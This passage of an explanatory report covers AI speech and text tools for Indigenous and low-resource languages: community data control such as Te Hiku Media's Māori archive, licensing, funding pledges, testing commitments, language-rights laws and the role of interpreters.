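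In late October 2025, the station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told a business forum in Melbourne that "each community must maintain control of its data". Harley (2025) reports in *Teaching the machines to speak* that Jones wants a network of small computing centres where the Indigenous communities that own them can process recordings locally. The station's main government-funded project, Papa Reo, is meant to help other small language communities build their own tools. Its seven years of funding began in 2020.

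### Open data and community control

*Open data* is data that anyone may copy, use and share. Its supporters argue that the people with the least money need it most. A student in Kampala or Lima can download an open collection, but may never get a reply to a request for a restricted one. *Swivuriso*, in which Marivate and colleagues present their South African recordings, notes that restricted datasets are hard for researchers in poorer countries to obtain. Funders such as the Gates Foundation have also called for open data.

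Communities can choose to share their language data openly. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) reports 191.1 hours of speech in 17 Quechua languages, 86% of it validated. Volunteers contributed the recordings to Mozilla's public collection, knowing that strangers would use their voices. The people recorded in Whisper's training data may not have known that strangers would use theirs.

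Te Hiku argues that giving everyone the same permission to use data doesn't benefit everyone equally. Most Indigenous people lack the engineers and computers needed to profit from open material, so large companies gain most from it. The station sees open release under these conditions as a new form of colonisation.

Supporters of openness can reply that companies will build the tools anyway. If the best recordings are closed, models will learn from worse material, as happened with machine-translated Greenlandic. This is a good argument about quality, but it does not answer the objection about consent, because taking poor material without asking does not give anyone a right to better material.

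Community control can also shut out the community's own members. Te Hiku acknowledges in its article that people sometimes guard knowledge so closely that it no longer reaches the next generation, and its solution is to share selectively. About 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the far north, and the station's website gives them access to the archive. Control still makes outside checking difficult, as with Te Hiku's private Māori test.

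The disagreement is mostly about recordings rather than software. Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser with open software from Mozilla, and Mahelona's presentation recommends open software and hardware. Programmers who release open software have chosen to give it away, whereas many of the people recorded in old archives never had that choice. For recordings, this is a convincing answer to critics who might call it unfair to use other people's open work while keeping one's own data closed. It is less convincing for a recogniser that a station builds with public money.

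Both sides also have to say who speaks for a community. In the far north, five tribes own a station, but Quechua speakers live in several countries and no single body could grant or refuse permission for all of them. Even Māori disagree among themselves. Taiuru calls Māori "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language, citing an online dictionary that charges its users and people who created Māori terms for phones and printers but did not share them. Not everyone objects to outside products, either. When Google Maps announced an AI voice for Māori place names in July 2026, Te Ao Māori News (2026) quoted a statement welcoming it as a step towards making Māori an everyday language.

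One person's rights can also conflict with a group's. To build a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, Keegan's team recorded the translator Ngaringi Katipa for 7 hours and 45 minutes. When 68 fluent speakers heard real and synthetic recordings, they correctly identified which was which 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Under ordinary intellectual property law, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because Katipa's ancestors handed it down, and is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes. If Katipa and the tribes ever disagreed, New Zealand law and Māori custom could give different answers.

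### Arrangements between open and closed

Many projects fall between the two positions. *Swivuriso* uses an open licence and adds guidance on responsible use, which keeps access easy but relies on users' goodwill. The Esethu licence lets researchers study the recordings freely but requires companies to follow the commercial route. Te Hiku's agreement with RNZ is stricter still, since it names the partner and the permitted uses. Marivate warns that such governance takes time and trust, which slows data collection.

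In 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a governance research centre, promoted another form, the *data commons*. In a data commons, a community collectively decides who may use its data and on what terms, and makes sure that benefits return to it. In *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Verhulst, Harris and colleagues call it a "middle path" between being left out of AI and having knowledge taken without consent. They add that no single set of rules would suit every community, and that imposing a standard from above would itself be a form of pressure.

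The three organisations brought Indigenous leaders, researchers, foundations and companies together in New York on 22 September 2026, and UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), participants called for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of design.

The practical result so far is a training programme for five or six Indigenous-led projects. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* lists six months of workshops, mentoring and help with funding proposals, followed by a presentation to possible funders, but does not mention grants. AIthropology Lab points out that the meeting created no binding rules, and that a technology company helped convene a discussion about limits on how others use Indigenous data. Microsoft's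 presence could let communities negotiate directly with a developer, but nothing in the programme obliges the company to accept their terms.

### What a licence can do on the open web

A licence gives someone permission to do what they otherwise could not. If they break its conditions, they lose that permission, and the rights holder may be able to sue. A licence therefore works only where the community had the power to refuse.

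Copyright gives some control over how language data is used, but it covers a particular recording or text, not a language's words, grammar or sounds. A licence on an older archive cannot stop a company from paying willing speakers to make new recordings, as Meta did for Omnilingual ASR. The copyright in old recordings may also belong to a broadcaster, a church or a visiting linguist rather than to the speakers. Some laws allow training without permission. In the European Union, developers may generally mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that use, so a clear notice can matter there. In the United States, courts have disagreed on whether training is fair use.

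Even a strong right is hard to enforce when nobody knows what a model was trained on. Te Hiku learned how much Māori audio Whisper had been trained on only because OpenAI published the figure. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, people may copy them onto thousands of computers, and deleting the original web page doesn't remove those copies. How much a licence can achieve therefore depends on where the material is.

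| Where the material is | What a licence can do |
|---|---|
| In an archive that shares it by agreement | Bind a known partner, whose access the archive can end |
| Behind an online service | Set conditions for each user, whose account the owner can close |
| On a public web page | Warn honest users and support a legal claim, but not prevent copying |
| In a model that others have downloaded | Very little, except perhaps help in a claim for compensation |

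Te Hiku uses its transcription service, Kaituhi, in the second of these ways. Te Hiku Media says the service's terms forbid anyone to use it to build Māori datasets or language models, and leave control of uploaded recordings with the people who upload them. Digital.govt.nz describes a New Zealand government lab that publishes cultural content under the Kaitiakitanga License by default. The lab puts the licence wording inside each image, report or video so that it stays with the file. This helps people who want to follow the rules, but scrapers can ignore it.

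The surest way to protect language data is to keep it off the open web and run the tools on the community's own machines. Craig's group at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, is considering how to bring back data that others have taken and host it on its own land. Local hosting requires equipment, staff and money every year. The Waikato voice uses hosting and computing power that a Wellington company donated for one year.

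## What governments, funders and developers are doing

Most remedies for the gap, including hosting language data locally, cost money every year. Since 2025, funders, governments and companies have promised much of that money, mainly for data and models. Some companies have also promised to test their models in more languages. Older laws require many public services to serve speakers of Indigenous languages, whether or not those services use AI.

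### The joint language commitment

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced the largest promise so far. *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports that 60 signatories want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI models serve poorly to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, NVIDIA, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF and the World Bank. About half are Indian or African organisations. Meta, which built speech recognisers and translators for over a thousand languages, is not on the list, and no Latin American government is either.

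The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets out four kinds of work: openly licensed data, benchmarks, tools that any developer can use, and safeguards for privacy, consent and data sovereignty. The signatories plan to begin this work together within a year. If they carry it out, it would help with two causes of the gap, the shortages of data and tests.

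The commitment includes no money. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that the foundation had pledged $1 billion for AI a week earlier, but for health, schooling and farming in general. Anthropic and the foundation also have a four-year, $200 million partnership starting in May 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education* (2026), Anthropic's half consists of staff support and credits for using its Claude models, and access in African languages is only one of the aims. Anthropic describes the partnership as a way to bring AI to areas that markets alone will not reach, which fits the economic explanation of the gap.

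Signatories face no penalty for doing nothing. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each has promised, and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill the larger gaps. The signatories expect to spend a year working out the coalition's structure and governance.

A tool that lists a person's language but answers badly in it would also technically meet the goal, because the person is still "able to use" it. The signatories write that AI should work well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them, but they have not yet turned that into a score or an error rate.

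Counting people rather than languages creates a second problem. If the coalition reached 99% of its 3.4 billion people, it would miss 34 million. Quechua, Guarani, Aymara and Nahuatl together have about 17 million speakers. The coalition could leave out all four languages, and hundreds of smaller ones, and still report 99% success.

### Programmes in Africa

The Masakhane African Languages Hub, a Kenya-based organisation that funds language technology, is the clearest example of funding that has reached projects. In January 2026 it invited proposals for datasets in 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). Its backers included Google's charity Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian development agencies.

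A second call, LINGUA Africa, followed in May with Microsoft as a partner. Each project could receive up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, according to iAfrica. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that by August the hub had chosen 26 of more than 800 applications, or about 3%, so the cash grants total at most $6.5 million. At the African Next Voices price of about $240 an hour, one full cash grant would buy roughly 1,000 hours of speech, enough to make a real difference in two or three languages.

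LINGUA Africa's results are still to come because its winners had only a few months to work before the end of 2026. African Next Voices has already produced much better speech recognition in South African languages.

Some governments are asking citizens for data instead of paying for it. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) describes a call in Togo for texts, recordings and translations to train models in the country's languages. Donations cost the state little, but someone still has to check them, and in Bambara and Puno Quechua checking took far longer than recording.

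### Programmes in India

Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, supplies translation and speech tools to other public bodies. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with the government's online purchasing site that should eventually let small suppliers use the site by voice in the 22 languages on India's official list and some others (IANS, *New govt initiative to boost multilingual access across public procurement ecosystem*, 2026). Only two of the 22, Santali and Bodo, are languages of tribal peoples, so Bhashini mainly helps speakers of large regional languages.

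The Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched a separate service, Adi Vaani, in September 2025, starting with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. By November 2026 it translated text in nine tribal languages, according to a government factsheet summarised in IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026). Native speakers supply words, sentences and recordings through state research institutes, and language experts check them before training.

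The ministry wants about 100,000 pairs of translated sentences and 100 hours of speech in each language. These targets are sensible. The first is far above the few thousand pairs that produced bad translations in the Taiwanese experiments, and the second is within the range that produced usable speech recognition in South Africa. By 15 October 2026 the institutes had contributed about 1.39 million sentences. That would cover the 900,000 pairs needed for nine languages if every sentence had a translation and the sentences were split evenly among the languages, which is unlikely.

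Few people use the service so far. It has about 6,500 monthly users, while India's 2011 census counted some 22 million speakers of the first four languages alone. That is fewer than one user for every 3,000 speakers. Weak translations, poor internet connections and lack of publicity could all be reasons, but the user count alone isn't enough to show which of them matter.

The ministry now wants to turn Adi Vaani into a national repository that also holds dictionaries and linguistic research. A presentation to the working group on this plan counted more than 400 tribal and Indigenous languages among the 780 spoken in India, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre plans national repository to preserve tribal languages* (2026), so nine languages are about 2% of the tribal and Indigenous total.

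Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026) reports that Mitesh Khapra of IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university, presented Indic-Transcribe, a new speech recogniser for 26 Indian languages and English, in August 2026. Google is paying for more than 150,000 hours of recordings from every district of India. Collecting by district rather than by language should bring in dialects and small languages that a list of languages would miss.

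### Programmes in Latin America

Latin American efforts have produced less so far. Semana's *Entrenan una inteligencia artificial para hablar lenguas indígenas* (November 2026) reported that Monarca Lab and the Brazilian company WideLabs were training a language model on Indigenous languages of Mexico, which has about 68. Monarca Lab's founder, Jessica Peña, expects results in a year. WideLabs has already built a model for Brazilian Portuguese that public justice bodies use in apps to guide people to legal services.

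That record shows that the company can put a model into public use, but Portuguese has plenty of text. For Otomí or Chatino, the developers will have to find or commission most of the text. A model trained only on what is already online would have the same shortage of data as the large models.

The Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm is supporting another project, GuaranIA, which aims to build models in Guarani. Guarani is a sound choice for a first attempt because it has millions of speakers and official status in Paraguay, and general-purpose models are rapidly improving at it. These advantages make it a weak test of whether the approach would work for languages that lack them.

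### Why large languages attract most of the money

Critics object that this funding goes mostly to languages with millions of speakers. The list of winners in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* partly supports this. Five of the 26 projects include Swahili, four include Hausa and four include Wolof. Only three include a language of a people who commonly identify as Indigenous in the narrower sense. Two of these cover Maa, the language of the Maasai, alongside larger languages. The third covers Tonga along with Tjwao and Doma, two very small languages of Zimbabwe.

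Funders can reply that the same grant helps far more people in Hausa than in Tjwao, and that many Hausa speakers are also poor and badly served. They can add that data in a large language sometimes helps its smaller relatives, as other varieties of Quechua probably helped speech recognition in Puno Quechua. But this benefit doesn't reach languages without a large relative, such as Tjwao, a Khoisan language unrelated to any of the big languages on the list.

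The first reply is a good reason to spend most of the money on large languages, but it doesn't justify spending nothing on small ones. The Tonga, Tjwao and Doma project shows that a funder can include very small languages in an ordinary competition. Reserving a fixed share of each fund for these languages would work better than relying on applicants to include them, because targets based on the number of people reached reward applicants for leaving them out.

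### Testing and publishing results by language

Developers can more easily ignore a language when nobody measures how badly their models perform in it. At its AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian government asked for more measurement. Companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, and one of the two pledges was to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

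The pledge is voluntary, but it went further than the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier, in which governments promised action towards "sustainable and inclusive AI" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pledge about underrepresented languages, especially in the Global South, but mentions no list of languages to test. If there is no such list, a company could keep the pledge by adding Bengali and Swahili tests without ever testing an Indigenous language of the Americas.

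In Nolan's article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a good sign that there were any commitments and hopes they will lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objects that the summit left out many of the dangers that delegates had discussed in private. His complaint is about safety in general, but the language pledge has the same weakness, because no government has the power to check it.

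Companies' published results cover few Indigenous languages. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported scores by language on MMMLU, a general knowledge test translated by professionals into 14 languages. These include Swahili and Yoruba, which are Indigenous in the broad African sense, but no Indigenous language of the Americas, Australia or the Pacific. The best public scores for general models in Quechua, Guarani and Fijian come from *M-GATE*, which a translation company publishes.

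Meta comes closest to full disclosure, though only for specialised systems. Its speech recognition results cover about 350 languages of the Americas, but they are based largely on clean recordings of people reading religious texts, so they can mislead as easily as a long list of supported languages.

Some developers admit weaknesses. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Scores for each language would be more useful, because a hospital in Malawi needs to know how well a model handles Chichewa. As soon as the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026) joined the joint language commitment, it called on the technologists taking part to test their systems in low-resource languages.

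Published scores would let buyers compare models and would embarrass companies with poor ones. But scores don't create training data, and testing in small languages depends on speakers who can judge free text, who are already scarce. A sensible, small first step would be to require any company that lists a language as supported to publish a result in it, based on speech or text that people did not simply read aloud or translate from English.

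### Laws that oblige public services

The oldest response has nothing to do with AI. Several countries give speakers of Indigenous languages a right to use them with the state.

| Law | Who must comply | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico's General Law of Linguistic Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2003) | Federal, state and municipal authorities | Indigenous languages are as valid as Spanish in public business, and defendants can have an interpreter |
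| Peru's Law 29735 (2011) | Public bodies | Speakers can receive services in their own language, with translation where they need it |
| Nunavut's Inuit Language Protection Act (2008) | Public bodies and businesses in the territory | Signs, reception and customer services in the Inuit language |
| Canada's Indigenous Languages Act (2019) | No one, as far as services are concerned | Federal institutions may offer services if they have the capacity and there is enough demand |

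A legal right to an interpreter can fail when the state does not provide interpreters. Jacinta Francisco Marcial, an Otomí woman from central Mexico, was imprisoned in 2006 on a charge of kidnapping federal agents. She had no interpreter at her trial, although the 2003 law was already in force. She was released in 2009, and the Mexican government publicly apologised to her in 2017. A better language model would not have prevented the injustice, because the authorities failed to use the remedy they already had.

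Language laws can also reduce the shortage of text. Nunavut's legislature publishes its debates in English and Inuktitut, and researchers have extracted about 1.3 million matched sentence pairs from them. Few Indigenous languages have anything comparable. Official translations probably helped Maltese in the same way. Paying people to translate laws, forms and debates gives a state a service immediately and training data later, neither of which it gets from buying a bad translation program.

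#### Rules on machine translation

Few rules deal directly with machine translation. The clearest is a 2024 US requirement that health services receiving federal money have a person review medical translations.

US immigration courts instead require anyone who submits a foreign-language document to attach an English translation and a signed statement in which the translator certifies their own competence and the translation's accuracy. Although a program can't sign this statement, a person can sign one for a machine translation, and a judge who doesn't read the language is unlikely to notice.

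Since September 2023, applicants who don't speak English have had to bring their own interpreter to interviews at US asylum offices. This moves the cost from the government to people who often have no money and speak languages with few interpreters. They will be the most tempted to use a free translation app, and its mistakes will count against them.

The European Union's AI Act treats some AI systems that help officials examine asylum claims as high-risk and requires testing and human oversight for them. But its preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can fall outside that category. This is a serious gap, because one wrong pronoun in an asylum statement can matter a great deal.

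### Interpreters and software

Interpreters fear that offices will buy software instead of paying them. The fear is reasonable, because an app costs less than an hour of an interpreter's time and an official who doesn't know Mixtec can't tell how badly it translates. If interpreters lose routine work, fewer people will train as interpreters, and courts will have nobody to call for serious cases.

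Supporters of the tools reply that many Indigenous languages have too few interpreters to replace. A clinic that can't find a Q'eqchi' interpreter in time has to use an app, ask a relative to interpret, or go without. This argument is strongest for simple messages, such as appointment reminders, and weakest for a diagnosis or a court hearing. It also depends on the app working in Q'eqchi', which is doubtful.

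A second reply is that collecting language data creates paid work for the same people. African Next Voices paid speakers and transcribers, and hospitals can pay translators to correct machine output. But one person can't interpret in court and transcribe recordings at the same time. In a language with a dozen trained bilinguals, a well-funded data project could worsen the shortage of interpreters for a year or two.

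Whether software supplements interpreters or replaces them depends more on the buyer's rules than on the technology. An office could use a human interpreter by default for any decision that affects someone's health, liberty or legal status, record each time it uses a machine instead, and spend the savings on training interpreters. Peru offers a partial model. Its culture ministry trains interpreters in Indigenous languages and keeps a public register so that other state bodies can find them.

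### The International Decade of Indigenous Languages

The United Nations General Assembly proclaimed 2022 to 2032 the International Decade of Indigenous Languages, and UNESCO leads it. Its global action plan calls for governments to draw up national plans and includes digital tools among its themes. The plan creates no legal duties, and governments and donors fund the work voluntarily.

The decade is most useful as an argument that communities can use with their governments. It puts Indigenous peoples at the centre of planning, under the motto "Nothing for us without us", while the joint language commitment puts developers and funders there. Their measures of progress also differ. The five-year commitment ends in 2031, a year before the decade, and by then the coalition could report billions of new users even if the number of children learning an Indigenous language at home had not grown.

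### Proposals that nobody has adopted

The most detailed plan for the Americas comes from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). In it, Lucas and colleagues propose 21 strategies (their numbered list has 22), ranging from supporting people who post in Indigenous languages on social media to extending internet coverage. The strategies address different causes of the gap, and some are much better targeted than others.

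| Proposal | Cause it addresses | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing online collections running | Too little text | Cheap, and saves material that already exists |
| Digitise manuscripts, books and old recordings | Too little text and speech | Large where archives exist, but needs the community's consent |
| Support social media creators | Narrow, formal text | Good for the language, but web archives rarely include the posts |
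| Agree on a common written standard | Divided spellings and dialects | Large, but some speakers may reject the standard |
| Better language identification | Mislabelled text | Useful at low cost |
| Put phones, browsers and search engines into the language | Few places to write it | Slow, and companies have to agree |
| Extend internet coverage and training | No access at all | Necessary, but does not improve any model |

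The team found several online collections that had gone offline because a domain had expired or nobody maintained the site. In 2024, a developer in Chile won wide praise for the first online translator between Spanish and Mapuche, but it soon had connection problems. Hosting and a technician would cost very little compared with training a model.

The proposal for common standards is the most contentious. Its example is Basque, whose scholars agreed on a unified written form in the 1960s that schools and broadcasters then adopted. Basque had one language academy and, later, a regional government with money. Quechua has neither across all the areas where it is spoken, and institutions in Peru still disagree over whether to write it with three vowels or five. Lucas and colleagues suggest flexible standards that let users choose a variety, which is easier on speakers but gives up part of the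 benefit for training models.

Developers could also apply one of the team's findings immediately. When an ordinary request failed, a more detailed one, such as one that repeated which language the model should answer in, succeeded in 23% of cases. An app could add those instructions automatically, although this can't help a model that doesn't know the language.

Some useful services in Indigenous languages need no AI. The Guatemalan bank Banrural installed cash machines that work in K'iche' and other languages as well as Spanish. For many everyday tasks this is better than a chatbot, because a few dozen fixed messages are translated once and the machine repeats them without adding new mistakes.

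Lucas and colleagues propose an international consortium of governments, cultural institutions, universities, technology companies and civil society groups to carry out the strategies. A working group would run local projects and involve Indigenous communities in decisions, while a public event and a programming contest would attract partners. The plan sets out everyone's responsibilities, but it is a recommendation that the IDB has not committed to follow. The report states that its opinions are not necessarily those of the bank or its member countries. The joint language commitment is now structured much like the proposed consortium, but it does not focus on the Americas.

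An August 2026 World Bank analysis compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it, and finds that English has nearly half of all addresses. Daniel Gerszon Mahler concludes that closing the gap will take deliberate investment in text and in local AI development. The analysis does not commit the bank to anything, but a month later the World Bank Group signed the joint language commitment. Because it lends to governments, it could make testing in local languages a condition of funding for digital public services, an option most other signatories lack.
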